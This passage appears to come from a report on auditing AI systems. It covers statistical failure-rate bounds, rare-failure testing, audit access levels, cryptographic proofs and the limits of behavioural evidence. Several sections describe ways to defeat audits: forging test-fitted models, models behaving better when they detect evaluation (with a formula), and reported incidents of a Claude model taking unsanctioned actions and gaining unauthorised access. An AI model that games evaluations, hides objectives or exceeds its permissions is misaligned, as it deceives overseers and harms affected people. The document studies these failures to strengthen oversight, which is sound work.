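The failure rate in such a claim is an average, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Suppose a dosing tool fails after 1% of ordinary meals and 6% of meals that follow exercise. If one meal in ten follows exercise, the overall rate is 1.5%, which meets a tolerance of 2%. For a patient who exercises before three meals in ten, the same tool has a failure rate of 2.5%, which exceeds the tolerance.

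deVadoss proves a limit on how much a wrong mix can matter:

error in the overall rate ≤ share of cases misplaced × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate)

In the example, the declared mix puts 20% of meals in the wrong category and the failure rates differ by five percentage points, so the error is at most one percentage point. An auditor with some idea of the worst failure rate in any situation can add this as a margin against honest mistakes.

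### The cost of protecting a small group

deVadoss calculates how often an audit of the whole population would miss serious harm to a small group. In his example, a system fails for 15% of the group and 2% of everyone else. The tolerance is 5% and δ is 2.5%. An auditor who tests 400 randomly chosen cases can allow up to 11 failures.

| Group's share of the population | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing, 400 cases | Chance of passing, 1,600 cases | Random cases needed to check the group itself |
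|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 85% | Almost 100% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 63% | Almost 100% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 33% | 91% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 4% | 9% | 1,560 |

A bigger audit makes the system more likely to pass, because the overall rate is within the tolerance. To protect the group, the auditor has to test a separate claim about it. This test needs 312 members of the group to give a system that treats them acceptably an 80% chance of passing. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample has to be a hundred times as large to include that many.

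The same multiplication turns the basic 299 cases into 29,900, and a sample of that size would still contain fewer than 299 members of the group about half the time. To keep the chance of wrongly passing any of ten groups to at most 5%, an auditor can allow a 0.5% chance for each, which raises the requirement from 299 failure-free cases per group to 528.

deVadoss ran all his studies on synthetic data and tested no real AI system. The subgroup figures do not suffer much from this, since they follow from the binomial formula and would hold for any real system with those failure rates. The hundredfold cost is less universal than it looks, however. It arises when the auditor has to take cases as they come, and an auditor who can seek out members of the group needs only the 312. This is often possible for age or sex. It is much harder for a rare illness or for a characteristic that the deployer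 does not record.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Levy and Perl's statistical test follows the public choice of a tolerance. It uses tools called RoMA and gRoMA, which are meant to estimate failure rates without waiting for enough failures to count.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe a way to measure how often small random changes to an input make a neural network misclassify it. The tester needs the network's outputs but not its internal workings:

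1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as an image of a pedestrian.
2. Make many randomly altered copies, keeping the changes within a set size. Levy and Perl call this size ε, and it is part of the operating conditions.
3. For each copy, record the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they do not, try to reshape them with a standard mathematical transformation.
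5. Use the average and spread of the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer's score crosses a chosen threshold.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends this from one input to a whole category. The tool applies RoMA to a random sample of correctly classified inputs, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average.

Most of the guarantee's strength comes from assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 altered copies have an average wrong-answer score of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve puts the chance of crossing it at about one in a billion. Without that assumption, finding no failures in 1,000 copies would show only that the chance is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the scores could follow any distribution,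 this average and standard deviation would guarantee only that the chance is below 2.7%. A sample of 1,000 also cannot confirm that the bell curve is accurate six standard deviations from the average, because none of the sampled scores are that far out.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact but slow calculation. On six small artificial networks, the results agreed to within one percentage point. This is encouraging, but the networks failed on between 10.6% and 95% of altered inputs, so simply counting failures would have worked too. One percentage point is ten million times a tolerance of one in a billion. For five tests on networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the exact calculation had not finished after 24 hours, so RoMA's accuracy there is unknown. Levy and Perl conclude that the method can provide the assurance that safety-critical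 uses require, but this evidence does not cover failure rates anywhere near one in a billion.

The bell curve also does not always fit. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they added typing errors, the curve did not fit, but the estimates still came within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures, which they found by trying every possible single-letter error. However, the models failed on about 5% to 6% of these altered sentences, so this success, too, is little evidence of how well the method estimates very rare failures.

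The test also starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. A braking system that misses 5% of pedestrians in ordinary images could get an excellent score for the other 95%. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random changes may miss a narrow range of inputs on which a network fails badly (a deliberately hidden fault would be even harder to find), and they exclude malicious attacks. The test seems useful for measuring how well a network handles noise, scratches and similar disturbances, but these are only one part of a failure rate.

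### One failure in a billion

Levy and Perl give the example of certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, with 99% confidence. (They write the error allowance as α.) They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance. Even if no case fails, the margin must shrink to 10⁻⁹, so the sample size is:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At 1,000 images a second, this would take about 73 million years. The exact bound requires about 4.6 × 10⁹ failure-free cases, which would take 53 days at the same speed. The choice of formula therefore changes the testing time by a factor of 500 million. A computer could run the shorter test, but somebody would have to find 4.6 billion independent images that represent real driving and know the right answer for each.

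The units also differ, because the aviation figure that Levy and Perl borrow is a rate per hour, while their test produces a probability per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If a single misclassified image counted as a failure, the tolerance per image would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the failure-free test would take more than 5,000 years. A real braking system might ignore one bad image, but then certifying it would require a model of how errors in successive images combine.

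In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. For one program from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli extended the trend in its failure rate and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

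Systems that act less often take less time to test. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't run it much faster than real time. If a system handled only one input a day and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 1.3 years for the same reliability. Insulin calculators and hiring tools are closer to this slower system. The main difficulty in testing them is finding out whether each dose or rejection did harm, and a faster computer does not solve that.

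Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after watching a system run without failure for a time t₀. If the observer knows nothing else about the system:

chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch it run that long without one.

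*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the failure-free formula to cars. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles when the paper was written. Kalra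 and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before release, at least for deaths.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. In *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2023) compared crashes of driverless cars from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, with those of human drivers. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. That is ample for comparing crashes but not deaths, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a death.

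A later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. This is good evidence about those cars and places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that the federal crash database, which exists mainly to track defects and enforce recalls, does not make such comparisons easy. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but an estimated true figure of 382, so a company that reports every crash could look twice as dangerous as equally careful human drivers. Most of Waymo's evidence also came from carrying the public, after the cars had already been allowed on the road, and it spans many versions of the software.

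### When direct testing costs too much

An auditor who cannot run enough real cases can simulate them. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, did this for a simulated car that overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches. Their method runs the controller from many random starting positions, counts the runs that end in a collision or off the road, and applies another form of the exact binomial bound. In one set of 50 trials, the original controller failed 46% of the time, and a version with five learned safety filters failed 4%. Two failures in 50 put the true rate below about 12% with 95% confidence, and more simulated runs could tighten this bound with little effort.

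The bound applies only to the simulated road, and only if real starting positions resemble the random ones. The other two vehicles in the simulator never change speed or lane, so even a million more runs would not show what happens when one of them brakes.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit an argument they made about 20 years earlier. They accept that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. In their view, the main doubt is then whether the test equipment works properly and the program that marks the answers is correct. If the marking program cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, a billion clean runs provide no evidence that that kind of failure is absent.

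Testing stress cases can save far more effort than simulation when failures cluster in known situations. Suppose a braking system can fail only in low sun on a wet road, which occurs on one journey in 1,000. To show that it fails on fewer than one journey in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 ordinary journeys without a failure. The auditor could instead stage the dangerous situation 299 times without a failure, because a failure rate below 1% there keeps the overall rate below one in 100,000. The saving disappears if low sun on wet roads is more common than the auditor thought, or if the brakes also fail in fog.

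An auditor can hedge by sampling every situation, taking extra cases from the dangerous ones and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Levy and colleagues warn that a few unusual cases with very large weights can then distort the estimate. An auditor also can't make the test harsher and assume that normal use will be safer. An engineer can learn something about normal loads by putting twice the usual weight on a beam, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software tends to fail on unusual combinations of events, not under greater amounts of some measurable stress. They regard stress testing as better for finding faults than for estimating a failure rate.

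The developer's record with earlier products is also evidence, but it is weaker than it may seem. If ten previous products all met the target and the auditor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a chance of (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. This assumes that the new product is like the old ones, which may not hold for learning systems even when they are trained in nearly the same way. Tabbara and colleagues trained their five safety filters with identical settings except for the initial random numbers. Used one at a time, the filters had failure rates ranging from 2% to 22% over 50 trials.

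Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, but Littlewood and Strigini find the gain modest. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must essentially have believed that before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini reject a single numerical limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated for all software, because the limit depends on the system, the budget and what people know about similar systems. If the evidence supports a rate no better than one failure in 10,000, an auditor can certify nothing better than that. The authority can then keep the system off the market or accept a looser tolerance, perhaps only early in the system's working life. Littlewood and Strigini call the second option a social and political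 decision about acceptable risk, and they prefer making it openly to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

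## Can an auditor trust what it is shown?

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in an audit as it does in use, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the driven wheels turning on rollers and the driver following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software tracked the speed, the length of the drive and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a test on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully when these matched the test and cut them back on the road.

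In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagen models and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported nitrogen oxide emissions far above the legal limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that such cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had software that lowered emissions during laboratory tests. The laboratory readings were accurate, so repeating them would only have made regulators more confident in the false conclusion that the cars met the limit on the road.

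### What each level of access reveals

How easily a developer can mislead an auditor depends partly on what the auditor is allowed to examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Measuring failure rates and gaps between groups |
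| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind an output | Spotting near misses and searching for failures more efficiently |
| De facto white-box | Any test on the full system, without copying its weights | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | All the weights and internal signals, with freedom to retrain | Searching for the worst case and studying how the system reaches its outputs |
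| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment records and the developer's own test results | Tracing faults to their source and finding out whom the data leave out |

Black-box access is often enough to measure a failure rate. An auditor can run 299 representative cases through a dosing tool and count the failures without seeing any weights. But black-box access is much weaker for finding rare failures, because nobody can try every input. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input alters the output and move step by step towards a failure. The auditor can also retrain a copy on a few examples, which sometimes brings back abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show. Documents help the auditor decide what to test. For example, an auditor who reads that the training records came only from adults knows to test the tool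 on children.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the system cannot distinguish an auditor's queries from a customer's.

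Laws are often written as if outside evaluators had more access than they get. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared the access presumed with the access available for 21 laws, policies and frameworks. They consider black-box tests sufficient for claims about bias or robustness. But in each of the seven cases they examined most closely, evaluators had too little access to check at least one kind of claim. The mismatch was worst for California's law on frontier AI, where checking claims about catastrophic risk would require evidence from inside the models. These ratings depend on how Seth and Sankarapu interpreted each text, although they report that plausible changes to the disputed ratings did not alter the overall result.

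### How a bad system can pass

A deployer can get an unsafe system through an audit by declaring easier operating conditions than the real ones. The dosing tool in the previous section exceeds a 2% limit if three in ten meals follow exercise, but a deployer can make it appear to pass by declaring that only one in ten do.

A developer that has seen the test cases can build a model that passes the audit but gets most other cases wrong. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that saves money by rejecting claims but has to prove to an auditor that its model is accurate. The insurer adds the auditor's cases, correctly labelled, to its training data, then surrounds each one with almost identical cases labelled "reject". A decision tree trained normally on these data gets every audit case right and rejects nearly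 everything else. In the paper's experiments, a model could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same population.

The attack also worked when the developer knew only a small part of the audit data. Statistical tests for tampering did not catch it, because the developer could add extra copies of the audit cases until the two datasets looked alike. A similar forgery defeats fairness audits. The model answers randomly on the audit cases, so that the groups' results come out equal, and decides by group membership on all other cases.

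The developer can also submit a good model and put a worse one into service, or use different models for different customers. Or, as at Volkswagen, the system itself may behave better when tested. Researchers have found language models that act differently when they infer that someone is evaluating them. deVadoss gives a formula for the effect:

apparent failure rate = p × (1 − d × c)

Here p is the true failure rate, d is the share of test cases that the system recognises, and c is the share of failures that it avoids on those cases. Suppose the true rate is 4%, the system recognises 90% of test cases, and it cuts failures on them by 80%:

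0.04 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.0112

The auditor measures a failure rate of 1.12%, so the system appears to meet the 2% limit even though its actual rate is twice that limit. The system would need to recognise only 63% of the test cases to bring the measured rate below 2%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, an auditor running 1,000 test cases can allow at most 12 failures, and this system has about a two-in-three chance of passing. With 5,000 cases, it would pass almost every time.

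### Sealing the model and the sample

Several remedies use a cryptographic commitment, which lets a file's owner keep the file secret now and prove later that it hasn't changed. The owner adds a long random number to the file and publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the two together. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file. When the owner later reveals the file and the number, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one. It is practically impossible to find a different file that produces the same hash.

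A developer that must commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test cases cannot fit the model to them. The method for auditing language models in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires this order. Luck and colleagues prove that when the test data are independent of both the model and its training data, a model that passes will also meet the requirement on new cases from the same population, up to a small error. A developer that sees the test data during one audit can prepare for the next, so the auditor needs new cases each time.

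Fresh cases do not help if the system can still tell that they are a test. deVadoss's sealed audit hides the test among real decisions:

1. Before the system starts work, the auditor picks some of its future decisions at random, such as 400 of the next 100,000.
2. The auditor publishes a commitment to this list.
3. The system makes all 100,000 decisions as usual.
4. Somebody independent of the deployer judges whether each decision on the list was a failure.
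5. The auditor reveals the list and the random number, and anyone can check them against the commitment.

The system cannot treat the sampled decisions differently, because nothing marks them while it is making them. The auditor cannot drop awkward cases afterwards. The sample comes from the deployed model under the conditions it meets in use, so a deployer gains nothing from a substitute model or a false declaration, at least while the audit lasts.

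deVadoss works out the difference for a system with a true failure rate of 6%, a limit of 5% and an audit of 400 cases. The system avoids 60% of its failures on any case that it recognises as a test.

| Type of audit | Chance that the bad system passes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, system recognises every test case | 74% |
| Ordinary, system recognises half of them | 8.7% |
| Sealed | 0.2% |

These figures follow from the binomial formula, but the audit's assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. If the deployer judges the outcomes, it can record failures as successes, and deVadoss has no statistical answer to that. The system must also be unable to tell, when it decides, which cases will be judged. A clinic that gave extra sensors only to the sampled patients would reveal the sample to any dosing tool that reads those sensors.

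Some outcomes can't be observed. A blood sugar reading can show whether a dose was too high, but nobody can observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A sealed audit also relies on counting harm to real people, so a regulator would need other evidence, or a small supervised trial, before allowing the system into general use.

### Penalising false declarations

An auditor who tests a system before release has to rely on the operating conditions that the deployer declares. deVadoss proposes charging the deployer later if the declaration proves wrong. A cloud platform or app store records which situations actually occur, and each case receives a score:

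score = Σ (declared share of situation j − yⱼ)²

The sum covers all the situations, and yⱼ is 1 for the one that occurred and 0 for the rest. Suppose 30% of the meals a dosing tool handles follow exercise. The deployer's average score is 0.42 if it declares 30% and 0.50 if it declares 10%. Declaring the true percentage gives the lowest possible average.

The regulator sets the penalty by multiplying the average score by a sum of money, λ. If a certificate is worth $1 million to the deployer and the false declaration raises its chance of getting one by 70 percentage points, lying is worth $700,000. Lying also adds 0.08λ to the expected penalty, so it is unprofitable only if λ is above $8.75 million. At that level, an honest deployer would also pay about $3.7 million, only because meals vary. A fair penalty would apply only to the amount by which the deployer's score exceeds that of a perfectly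 accurate declaration.

deVadoss simulated 500 deployments. With no penalty, systems that broke the limit had a 46% chance of being certified on a false declaration. With λ at five times the value of the certificate, the chance fell to 1.2%, and at ten times it was 0.2%, the same as under honest declarations. No finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice, because halving a small lie halves the gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The penalty instead limits how much failure a lie can hide:

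hidden failure rate ≤ ½ × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate) × √(C × V / λ)

C is the number of situations and V is the value of the certificate. The dosing tool has two situations, with failure rates of 1% and 6%, so with λ at ten times V the limit is 1.1 percentage points. That is large relative to the 2% tolerance, and halving it would take a penalty four times as large. The scheme also needs someone to record how people really use the system, and it penalizes a deployer for changes nobody could have foreseen.

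### Proofs about a secret model

Developers often refuse to let auditors see a model's weights, but a zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor that a statement about a model is true without revealing them, once the developer has cryptographically committed to the model. The developer's software rewrites the calculation behind the statement as equations between polynomials and commits to those polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail if the auditor tests the equations at a random point from an enormous range. Random masking keeps the answers from revealing the weights.

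*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to individual decisions. A bank commits to its credit model, which stops it from using different models for different customers. Each applicant then receives a decision, a distance and a proof that the decision would have been the same whatever their protected characteristics, even if their other details had differed by up to that distance. On German credit records, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and seconds to check, but the networks were tiny, with at most ten units in their two hidden layers. Under this method, all other details also count as legitimate grounds for a decision, so a proof would not expose a bank that used postcodes as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

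*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, which also covers training. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. It can then prove that its answer to an auditor's question about the data or weights is correct. One audit checked whether a film recommender was ranking an item lower than its model implied. This audit cost $0.42 for an answer accurate to within five percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within one point. An audit that had to prove two complete training runs cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated data.

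Proving every training step is still far too slow for large models. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes per step for a modest image network, so they prove only the finished model's score on text the auditor picks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that small changes to one input cannot change a network's answer. The method handles 2.9 million parameters, compared with about 100 for earlier fairness proofs.

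Progress has been faster on proving that a committed language model produced a given output. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens, or pieces of text, from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor.

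| Work | What the proof covers | Model size | Time to prove | Time to check | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Fairness of one decision | At most ten hidden units | 1.17 minutes | Seconds | Yes |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | Small image classifier | 48–328 seconds | 0.01 seconds | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | Stability around one input | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | Yes |
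| zkLLM | One run of a language model | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on 512 tokens, main operations only | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds | Yes, in the full design |
| Solberg | 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | No |

Solberg puts the cost of proving a model's outputs at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price per case, proving the outputs would cost about $19 for a 299-case audit and about $190,000 for the three million cases needed at a tolerance of one in a million, and somebody would still have to judge the answers.

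Each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. The system also works only with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. That version's first choice of next token matches the original's 86% of the time, and a deployer would have to put it into service for the proof to apply to what users receive.

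Anthropic's FlashProve system does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 111 tokens a second on one processor. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. FlashProve does not check the random selection many chatbots use to choose among likely words.

A proof covers only the committed files, however large the model. Suppose a lender's records count every applicant it rejected as a defaulter. The lender can prove that it trained its model correctly on those records and that the model predicts them with 99% accuracy, but the model will keep rejecting the same kinds of people. Cryptography can't show that the records are accurate. An auditor has to establish that separately, by collecting new data or checking a sample of the records against what happened to the people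 in them.

### Attested hardware

Another way to test a secret model is to run it inside a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a statement of which software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The secure hardware loads a published testing program and signs a description of it.
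2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
3. The program runs the test and publishes the overall score, with hashes of the model and the test.
4. When the model is in service, the hardware signs each answer, so that users can check that it came from the model that was tested.

This protects the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's, because the developer never sees the test questions. Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed model with 8 billion parameters. The prototype processed fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. They expect graphics processors with the same protection to cut the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

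Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to break into several such hardware environments. Repeating the audit on different makers' hardware makes a false result less likely, but then a single compromised device is enough to leak the model.

Attestation stops a developer from swapping models, but a model can still detect a test and behave differently. The software that detected emissions tests in Volkswagen's cars was the same in the laboratory and on the road, so a signed hash would have matched in both places.

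### Secrecy and access

Developers have good reasons to keep model weights secret, as well as self-serving ones. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. They can reveal personal details from the training data, and Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital that cannot release its model without risking a breach of US health-privacy law. Weights also help attackers find inputs that make a system fail, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has leaked.

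Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors deeper access without handing over a copy:

- Auditors can run tests remotely through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They can first develop those tests on a mock version of the model and data.
- They can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.
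- Contracts and law can punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

None of these is completely secure. Some harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests. They argue that auditors could be made no riskier than a developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This argument relies on an analogy with other industries, but it is a fair reply to a company that gives hundreds of employees, but no auditors, access to its weights.

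Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust than any of these arrangements, but they cover only the claims that someone thought to specify in advance. An auditor with access to the weights and documents can also investigate unexpected findings. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as evidence for auditors to use in a wider assessment of compliance.

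The right compromise between access and secrecy depends on the safety claim being checked. An auditor checking the failure rate of a hiring or dosing tool can learn most of what matters from a sealed sample of real decisions and a record of which model made them, neither of which exposes a trade secret. But the worst failures of a general-purpose model may be rare and hard to provoke, so the auditor needs to search the model's internals. It seems reasonable to require the developer to allow this, under supervision and on its own premises, as a condition of selling the model.

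## What can be done about claims that testing cannot settle?

An auditor can settle a claim about a rate, such as "this dosing tool causes dangerous lows after fewer than 1% of meals", by counting. But no number of clean tests can prove that something is absent, as in the claims "this model has no hidden objective" and "nobody could use this model to cause a catastrophe", though a single counterexample would refute either one.

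Clean tests still count for something. Suppose that a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in any single test with probability s, and that a model without one always passes. After n clean tests:

odds of a hidden objective = odds before testing × (1 − s)ⁿ

An auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective might run 5,000 tests and find no sign of one. How much that lowers the 10% depends on s, the chance that a single test would expose the objective if it existed. If s is one in 1,000, the auditor's estimate falls to about 0.07%. If s is one in a million, it stays just under 10%. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in it, s is zero and the tests provide no information. The auditor doesn't know s, and it is lower for models that are better at concealment, so testing is least informative about the most worrying models.

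This problem has already come up with real models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or the models detecting that they were being tested. Both explanations predict transcripts without unsanctioned actions, so collecting more transcripts would not resolve the disagreement.

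Searching old records can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least 47% of such cases (0.47⁴ is about 0.05).

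### The argument about fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu, whose comparison of laws with auditors' access came up in the previous section, build a general argument on this weakness:

1. Recent laws and policies call for evidence that advanced models lack hidden objectives, will not escape control and have limited capacity for catastrophe.
2. Developers and evaluators mostly supply behavioural evidence, such as test scores and the results of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
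3. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same behavioural evidence as a model that never had it.
4. Behavioural evidence therefore cannot verify these claims, and a law that accepts it overstates what anyone knows.
5. Evidence from inside the model could help, although the methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when independent parties cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence doesn't support the step from what was observed to what was claimed.

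The third premise is correct for a model that conceals perfectly. If a model occasionally fails to conceal, a long clean record lowers the odds, by the formula above, so "cannot verify" is too strong. But nobody knows how to tell from the outside which kind of model is being tested.

The first premise depends on how Seth and Sankarapu coded the 21 instruments in that comparison. They treated access as available if evaluators routinely had it under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They marked an instrument green if evaluators had enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if the access needed was not in use at scale. Sixteen were amber, three were red, and one, Singapore's AI Verify, was partly green. They did not code the remaining instrument, a United Nations resolution. AI Verify did best because most of its claims are about things tests can measure.

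This coding is the weakest part of the paper. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the others. One of the four was SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which they say has no civil penalties, although it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The colours also do not always follow the stated rule. SB 53, South Korea's AI law and the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models all have the same access rating (behavioural tests plus documents), but SB 53 is red and the other two are amber. The explanation for SB 53 suggests that Seth and Sankarapu judged it by the evidence needed to prove the absence of hidden objectives, which they think the law takes for granted. But the law requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk.

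However, the main conclusion doesn't depend on all 21 codings. It applies whenever a company claims that something dangerous is absent and supports the claim mainly with tests, whatever the law requires. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present.

### Evidence from inside the model

The simplest internal evidence comes from a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's internal signals. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is useful for monitoring, but if only ten answers in a million were deceptive, the probe would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 10,000 honest answers. Someone would have to check all of these, and the answers it didn't flag could still include a kind of deception that was missing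 from its training examples.

They also cite a contest in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did much better than a team without access to the training data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from the data.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which an outside verifier would reproduce three kinds of evidence inside secure hardware:

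- A probe must detect the relevant concept reliably in cases that it has not seen.
- Disabling particular components must change the behaviour they supposedly control.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the relevant structure appeared during that training.

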